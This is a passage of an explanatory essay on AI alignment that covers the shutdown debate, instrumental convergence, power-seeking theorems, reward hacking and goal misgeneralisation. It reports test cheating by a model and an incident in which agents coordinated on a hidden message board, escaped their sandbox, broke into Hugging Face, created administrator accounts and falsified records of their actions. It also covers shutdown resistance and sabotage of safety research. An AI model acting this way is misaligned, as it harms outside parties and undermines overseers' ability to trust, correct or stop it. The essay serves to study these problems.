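Towards the end of the thread, LeCun listed what he thought both sides might accept. People can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to update an objective and should do so whenever bad effects emerge. They should also be able to train a machine's objective easily through simple interaction, much as parents teach children. He suggested that the two sides still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that "somehow" nobody could change.

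If the coffee robot's owners change its goal from coffee to tea, it will bring less coffee. A robot that judges its plans by how much coffee they produce therefore has the same kind of reason to prevent the change as to lock the door.

Bengio thought the debate came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they value. He wasn't certain that they can, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they will. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. If he is right, they disagree partly about how much risk is tolerable, which more research on robots would not settle. Bengio also worried that somebody might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity even if safe designs existed.

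LeCun also objected that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to that objective, so it could not depart from its original behaviour. This description was fair in 2019 but is less so now that companies sell software agents that plan their own steps. He was still right to distinguish a system shaped by an objective from one that pursues it.

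### From coffee to almost any goal

Instrumental convergence extends the coffee argument to almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any efficient goal-directed system would develop certain drives without being programmed to, unless its designers took care to prevent them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: to become more efficient, to keep its goal from changing, to acquire resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown.

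In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument as a thesis that some instrumental values would help an agent reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and concluded that a very intelligent machine could have a goal indifferent to people. LeCun and Zador start from a similar premise, that intelligence does not supply goals, but conclude that people get to choose the goal.

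In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two easily confused claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The coffee robot cares only about coffee, so it would pursue whatever helps it get coffee.

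### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's thesis is about many goals, so one way to test it is to count how many it holds for. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether power-seeking follows from the structure of the problems machines face, or whether people merely project it onto machines, as LeCun and Zador suspected.

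"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves the rewards unspecified and examines what would be optimal under most ways of assigning them. Suppose a robot can stay permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garden, or be switched off permanently, and each of these four outcomes has a different reward. A robot that cares only about its long-run average reward will choose the outcome with the highest reward. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards. In the other 18, the robot does better to stay on.

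The proof starts with any deal in which "off" has the best slip and swaps that slip with the kitchen's, so that the robot now does best to stay on. Each deal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with a different deal that favours staying on, so at least half of all deals favour staying on, whatever is written on the slips. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for the small environment in the original paper. That environment has three places besides "off" where an agent can stay for good. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man, the video-game character, to die immediately.

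Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best total score the agent can get starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, γ is the discount rate, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction keeps the result finite for a patient agent, one with γ close to 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

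The shutdown result depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which real trained systems rarely do in complicated settings.
- It maximises its average reward over the long run and ignores what it earns on the way.
- Being off is a single state that it can never leave.
- "Most" means most ways of dealing out the same rewards, with each deal counting equally.

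The last assumption matters most to the dispute over design, because designers do not assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. The theorem supports the conclusion that an agent of this kind will usually accept shutdown only if its designers aim for that, but it doesn't show how often they will succeed. It also doesn't prove that agents will seize resources at people's expense, which the paper offers only as a conjecture. A related result suggests that optimal agents tend not to smash a vase right away, because an intact vase leaves more options open.

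Turner has since become one of the harshest critics of this approach. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in machine learning. The theorem treats reward as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that shapes behaviour, and the finished system may not pursue it at all.

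### Does survival help with goals nobody knows?

Philosophers who study the general thesis have found less convergence than Bostrom did. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how a rational agent would tend to choose if her basic desires were random. He finds that she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more options later. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he does not find the same bias towards self-preservation, and gives no better than even odds that she will choose in ways that promote her survival.

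This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, though how the model treats the world after shutdown may explain part of the difference. Turner and colleagues represent everything that happens after shutdown as one state with one reward. But the world continues after a robot is switched off, and the robot's goal may concern that world. For example, one robot might score a point for bringing the coffee, while another scores a point if the family has coffee. If the person who switches the robot off then makes the coffee herself, the second robot loses nothing by letting her switch it off.

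Thorstad makes a related objection with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander around but never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so people could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we could no longer predict much about the agent's behaviour from the number of states, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

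This seems a strong objection to treating the theorem's count as a forecast. It doesn't affect the coffee robot, because we know the robot's goal and Dreamland has no coffee.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the thesis takes for granted what it means for survival to promote a goal. It might mean making the goal more likely, or making the world fit it better, and he argues that neither kind of account supports a dangerous form of convergence. An MDP avoids this problem because it defines what helps the robot in terms of expected reward. His criticism therefore applies more to claims about intelligent agents in general than to Russell's example.

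Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. They reason that someone who gives up a goal no longer has it, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. If they are right, a coffee robot that let its owners turn it into a tea robot would not be irrational. But the robot could still resist the change. If it plans by scoring every future by the amount of coffee in it, it will give the change a low score. The argument also doesn't cover shutdown, which stops the robot from pursuing its goal without changing the goal.

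In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives little reason to fear a coffee robot, but somewhat more reason to worry about the very powerful systems Bostrom had in mind.

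### A robot with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026) makes the objection most relevant to careful design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The argument from instrumental convergence is that if staying on would help with a goal, an agent with that goal will probably try to stay on. But an agent can have many goals, some of which may be about people, and staying on may serve one goal and damage another. Nobody can tell whether the agent will try to stay on without knowing its goals and how much weight each has.

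Suppose the coffee robot also gains *w* points for respecting the family's wishes about the switch, and gets none of them if it locks the door. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.99 + *w* and locking the door is worth 0.999, so the robot will leave the door open if *w* is above 0.009. A single goal of this kind also gives it a reason not to hide, lie or use other tricks that the designers never listed. For the robot whose future cups are worth 100, however, *w* would have to be nearly 1, about a hundred times as much. The weight given to people's wishes may therefore have to increase with the value of the robot's task.

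Thorstad is mainly interested in catastrophes, where his case is stronger. He argues that an agent would have to care very little about people to prefer disempowering humanity to switching off. Evidence that an agent would bend a rule to finish its work comes nowhere near showing that it cares so little. But smaller harms also matter in a household, where a robot could care far too much about its owners to destroy humanity and still lock a door on them.

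Thorstad thinks modern language models already understand enough about morality to avoid the crude mistakes in Russell's examples. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it proposed sensible strategies and refused to consider giving people tumours. This is decent evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent with a job to finish, because Thorstad asked what it would do and gave it nothing to act on.

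Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose 2023 theorem builds on Turner's work, tried to account for training. They assumed that a system learns a reward function that works well in every situation it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The swapping argument then applies to any new situation, because training has settled nothing about it. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time is no more likely to steal it just because there are several bad things one could do with a snake. People learn what theft is and apply the idea to new cases, and he argues that today's models do this too. He accepts that current training may include too little practice with shutdown requests and that adding more would make systems safer.

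His reply makes the assumption look implausible for systems that have learned general ideas from a lot of data. Researchers have to find out by experiment how well these systems apply those ideas to being switched off.

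## Can designers write down everything a robot must not do?

LeCun's answer to the coffee robot was to put safeguard terms in its objective. Such a robot is only as safe as its designers' list of forbidden harms is complete. Gaps in the list matter because the robot can often raise its score by using up things the list leaves out.

### Why a robot sacrifices what its objective omits

Suppose a household robot has nine units of effort to divide among speed, tidiness and human safety. Safety effort includes scanning the floor for a toddler. The family cares about all three, and each extra unit spent on any of them helps less than the one before, so the true value of a split is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The designers forgot about safety, so the robot's score adds only the square roots for speed and tidiness.

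The robot starts with 2 units of effort on speed, 2 on tidiness and 5 on safety. Its software then keeps moving units to wherever they raise the score.

| Speed | Tidiness | Safety | Robot's score | True value to the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the family benefits, because the robot was being more cautious than they needed. The true value rises from 5.06 to 5.20, the most that nine units of effort can produce. After that the robot's score keeps rising while the true value falls, reaching 4.24 when no effort goes to safety. The largest loss comes from moving the last unit away from safety, which adds 0.24 to the robot's score but lowers the value the family gets from safety by 1, a net loss of 0.76.

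A little optimisation helped this family, but a lot hurt them. A company that tested the robot only as far as the second row would see the score and the family's satisfaction rise together, and might reasonably decide to let the software search harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation power among the proposed responses to flawed objectives. Such a limit is hard to set because designers can't tell from the robot's score when it has passed the best split.

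Russell's claim that a system will often push the variables missing from its score to extremes has a mathematical counterpart. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute.
- Every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
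- Each attribute has a floor, a level below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's score rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot keeps going until it can't raise the score any further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If the robot were still spending any effort on safety, it could score higher by moving a little of that effort to speed, so the state would not be final. They point out that this isn't surprising and may not be bad. If the designers had forgotten only the polish on the underside of the table, the family would lose very little.

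The second, more alarming theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will push the person's well-being below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when extra units of each attribute bring less and less benefit. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall so low that life becomes terrible before the attribute reaches its minimum. The nine-unit robot does not meet the second condition, because its family still has a value of 4.24 when safety reaches zero.

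Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The example also suggests that designers are most likely to leave out what they can't easily measure, which may be what people care about most.

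These theorems depend heavily on the assumption about shared resources. In a real kitchen, safety and speed often go together, because a robot that knocks over a pan has to stop and clean up. Scoring the robot on speed would then give people some protection, even if the score didn't include their safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies once the robot has used up all such easy gains and can become faster only by taking risks, and many robots will never search hard enough to reach that point.

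A designer could also tell the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any rise in the score would then be a real improvement. But the robot would need a way to hold constant many things that nobody had listed. It would also miss some improvements. For example, the nine-unit robot would have to keep all 5 units on safety, and the family would stay at 5.06.

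### Can a simpler score be safe?

A score that leaves some things out would be enough for a designer if it never rose when the true value fell. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a score exists. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. They call a written score *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true value.

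In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the score gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner would prefer. If the score counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two. A score of 1 for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, rather than the kitchen alone.

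These scores are no longer safe once the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. Under the score that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, averages 0.6 points a day. A robot that cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day averages only 0.5 points a day, though it is worth 1.5 to its owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may choose any mixture of actions, a written score is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two treats all behaviour as equally good. The written score and the true value are both weighted sums of how often the robot does each thing, so if the weights differ, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well, or only policies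 that are nearly free of randomness.

Robots that choose from a finite list of policies can be an exception. If the policies differ from one another in more than one way, there is always a safe score that ranks them differently from the true value and still prefers some to others. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a score exists for any finite list, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. With only two policies of unequal value, for example, another score must rank them in the same order, reverse them or tie them, so it can't be safe, different and useful at once. Even when a safe score exists, it need not be a simpler version of the true value, since a useful simplification exists only under further conditions. The exception fits the dinner robot, which was harmless while it picked from fifty recipes. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe score exists,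 and designers still have to find it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to errors in a robot's world model. It reaches a similar impossibility result but finds no comparable exception for finite lists. This raises a difficulty for LeCun's proposal to build safer systems around world models, because a planner could exploit a wrong prediction just as it could exploit a badly written score.

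The impossibility result is less worrying than it sounds, because its definition of "hackable" is very broad. A score for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable score doesn't guarantee hacking, citing experiments by Pan and others in which training on deliberately flawed scores led to hacking in five of nine cases.

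*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, taken from Laidlaw and others. A score that normally tracks the true value counts as hackable only if maximising it leaves people worse off than some reference behaviour would. This definition is more useful to an engineer, who usually wants to know whether the new robot will be worse than the old one. The nine-unit robot's score would count as hackable, since 4.24 is less than the 5.06 the family started with. The paper describes a way to repair a score with feedback and proves that the repaired score is not hackable in this sense.

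### A model that cheats on its tests

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. By 2026, reward hacking could determine the apparent result of a test of an AI model.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

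The model's estimated ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

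METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This means a model can cheat by breaking a written rule, so a longer list of prohibitions helps only if the system follows it. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might make it cheat less.

### The Hugging Face incident

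A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents behaved the same way outside the test environment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
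|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a shared software service offline after finding that agents have compromised it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
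| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

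Much of the trouble began with tasks that no agent could complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they started looking for ways to fool the scorer.

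METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to ordinary cheating, and describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Fortune (2026) had also reported earlier that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. METR's reading deserves weight because its investigators studied the agents' recorded reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and OpenAI did not pay them. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Nobody in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

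The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. They were pursuing a mistaken idea of the written objective. A designer who studied only the objective would not have predicted this.

The agents' reasoning also supports Thorstad's point that modern models understand what people would object to. One agent noted that it should not do real harm to outside systems and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". This understanding was enough to stop some agents, but others with the same training went ahead.

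OpenAI's account also contains good evidence for careful design. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and one hundredth of a large number of attempts may still be too many. The incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

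### Can people correct the objective afterwards?

The best reply is that designers don't have to get the list right the first time. They can add a safety term to the nine-unit robot as soon as they notice it has become dangerous, which is how engineers improve most products.

LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook's decision to stop optimising for clicks, and later for time spent in the app. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun added that the company had acted to limit clickbait and had favoured posts shared by friends over material from publishers.

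LeCun inferred that people can correct objectives as problems appear, and thought this would be much easier with machines than with people. Societies can influence a person only through education, laws and punishments, but engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

Russell took the episode as proof that competent people choose wrong objectives. He thought it was fortunate that Facebook could reset this one, but he assumed that the platform was still maximising some fixed objective. He added that the platform belonged to a corporation with its own fixed objective, profit, and "that means we cannot switch it off".

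LeCun's inference seems right about the software, and Russell's seems right about the company. Nothing in the recommendation system prevented the change, and engineers replaced its objective when their employer told them to. But the company had to change the objective twice, because time spent in the app also turned out to be a poor substitute, and billions of people were using the product in the meantime. Outsiders who noticed the harm first could not correct it themselves.

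Russell also compared omitted values to what economists call externalities, such as harms to people outside a transaction. A government can measure a factory's pollution and tax it, but it is much harder to measure how much a recommendation system has changed what people want or believe. Russell has claimed, without demonstrating it, that social media algorithms increase clicks by changing users' preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. If he is even partly right, giving the algorithms a new objective would not restore users' earlier preferences.

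Bengio argued that people have less warning of a flawed objective, and less time to react, as tools and organisations become more powerful, because these can exploit the flaw more easily and do more harm. When people had only weak tools, their mistakes did limited, local damage.

### When correction works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed a version of their model in which the person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can keep its objective, replace it or turn the robot off. If the robot may do anything that raises its score, however wasteful, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. The person can do better if the robot reduces an attribute left out of its objective only when it needs the resources for one that is included. She can then list whatever matters most at the moment and change the list as circumstances change.

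The nine-unit robot shows how this would work. At the start, extra speed is worth about 0.35 per unit to the family and extra safety only 0.22, so leaving safety out of the score does no harm. When the robot reaches three units of each, an extra unit of any of the three is worth the same. The family should then stop the robot or add safety to the score. By the third row of the table, extra safety is worth twice as much as extra speed. If the robot goes from the first row to the last between two checks, the family cannot correct it in time.

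Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react. They also note that it must not prevent people from changing its objective. In their model, careful design makes a robot beneficial only if people can switch it off or at least intervene in some other way.

Under this model, relying on correction appears to depend on three conditions: people can see the fault, they can undo the harm or stop it while it is small, and they can still change the system.

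People can fix only the faults they notice. METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model seemed to cheat much less, since it might have learned to hide its cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already studied ways to avoid detection by altering the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

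Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs. Its staff had seen the first message board more than six weeks before the break-in. After the break-in began, it took eight days for an alert to start the investigation and another day to make the connection. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running on these tests. This supports LeCun's case, because better engineering could have revealed the fault in time.

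Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but neither company could undo the copying of private data. Irreversible harm matters even more with physical robots, because a software update that restores the nine-unit robot's attention to safety can't undo an injury it has already caused to a toddler.

A system can also keep a fault after people think they have corrected it. In early July, OpenAI removed the agents' stolen access, blocked the routes they had used and restarted its tests. Within about a day, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while the earlier board and internet access were available. The repair blocked the known routes but left the agents just as ready to look for others. Changing what a system has learned to do is harder than changing a line in its objective, because training can instil goals that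 differ from the written ones.

By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The responders also stopped the test, and by 25 July OpenAI had ended all use of the model responsible. OpenAI's reports on the response don't describe the agents trying to prevent the shutdown. Still, a system with that kind of access could interfere with the tools people need to correct it, whether or not anyone gave it a reason to.

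OpenAI has since started rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants to automate shutdown in severe cases, because its agents can do too much damage while a person investigates.

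## Does training produce the goal the designers wrote?

Even if the designers write the right objective, the robot may not learn it, because engineers don't type a goal into most modern AI systems. They put the system through many training situations, score its behaviour against the objective, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If two different goals would lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, the designers can't tell from the scores which one the robot has learned.

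Suppose the makers of the dinner robot respond to the problem with the cat by penalising harm to any pet. They train the robot in a thousand kitchens, and in every one the cat wears a collar. A robot that spares pets would earn the same score as a robot that spares anything with a collar, so the makers would not find out which one they had built until a family took the cat's collar off.

A system can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Adding a complete list of safeguard terms to the objective would not prevent it, because the system could still learn a goal that differs from the written objective.

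### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and the ones that earn reward become more likely. The researchers used it to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

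In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the far right.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw score can look good. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

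Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent had no single goal. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall. One part of the system had learned to go right and another had learned to value the wall, so an engineer who inspected only one of them would have misjudged what the agent would do.

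Another of their games bears on LeCun's claim that instrumental goals drive behaviour less strongly than hard-wired ones. The agent received reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Training had turned a step towards the goal into something the agent pursued even when it no longer helped. A robot might likewise come to pursue staying switched on, which helps with nearly every task it trains on, but this experiment did not test that.

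Language models make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned that it must ask a question before answering.

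The researchers' most worrying example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following the bot, even though it could observe that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. The stuck agent did less badly, because the other used its navigation skill to visit the spheres in the wrong order.

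These faults can be easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better at test if just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. But somebody has to realise that the coin's position matters, just as the dinner robot's makers would have had to think of collars. The fix can also take more variety than that. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had moved around quite a large part of the maze.

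LeCun could fairly reply that he wants a different kind of machine, a planner that uses its written objective while it acts and so does not have to infer it from rewards. But the planner would still have to learn what a pet looks like, and it could learn to recognize pets by their collars.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

CoinRun agents are small, and the researchers deliberately made their training ambiguous. Large language models learn from far more varied material, but fine-tuning can still change their behavior well beyond what the training examples show. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and gives no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations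 unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in control experiments, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone can't have been the cause. The model may have learned to play the sort of assistant who would slip flaws into a person's work without telling them, an interpretation that Dubiński and colleagues discuss.

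Narrow training can corrupt a model but often doesn't, and how often it does depends heavily on the model and the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 models, and another that found misaligned answers well under 1 per cent of the time. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent in three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data.

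Real developers rarely train on bad data alone. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the models the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | With the code format, 20% insecure code | With the code format, 90% insecure code |
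|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The helpful answers hid the misalignment in these models from anyone who tested them with plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful answers, and code-related cues still brought the misalignment back. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

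### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Companies can easily reward cheating by accident, because a model may find a loophole in the tests that score its work. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study, reported by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, that trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

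The most reliable remedy in that study was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but this doesn't lead to other misconduct. This fits the result with educational code, because using a trick that the instructions permit implies little about what sort of assistant the model is.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems, altered the tests to make them wrong, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then ran simulated scenarios, including some in which a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not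 in models trained with inoculation prompting or on a version of the tasks without loopholes. That is good evidence for careful design, since fixing the tests removed the source of the problem.

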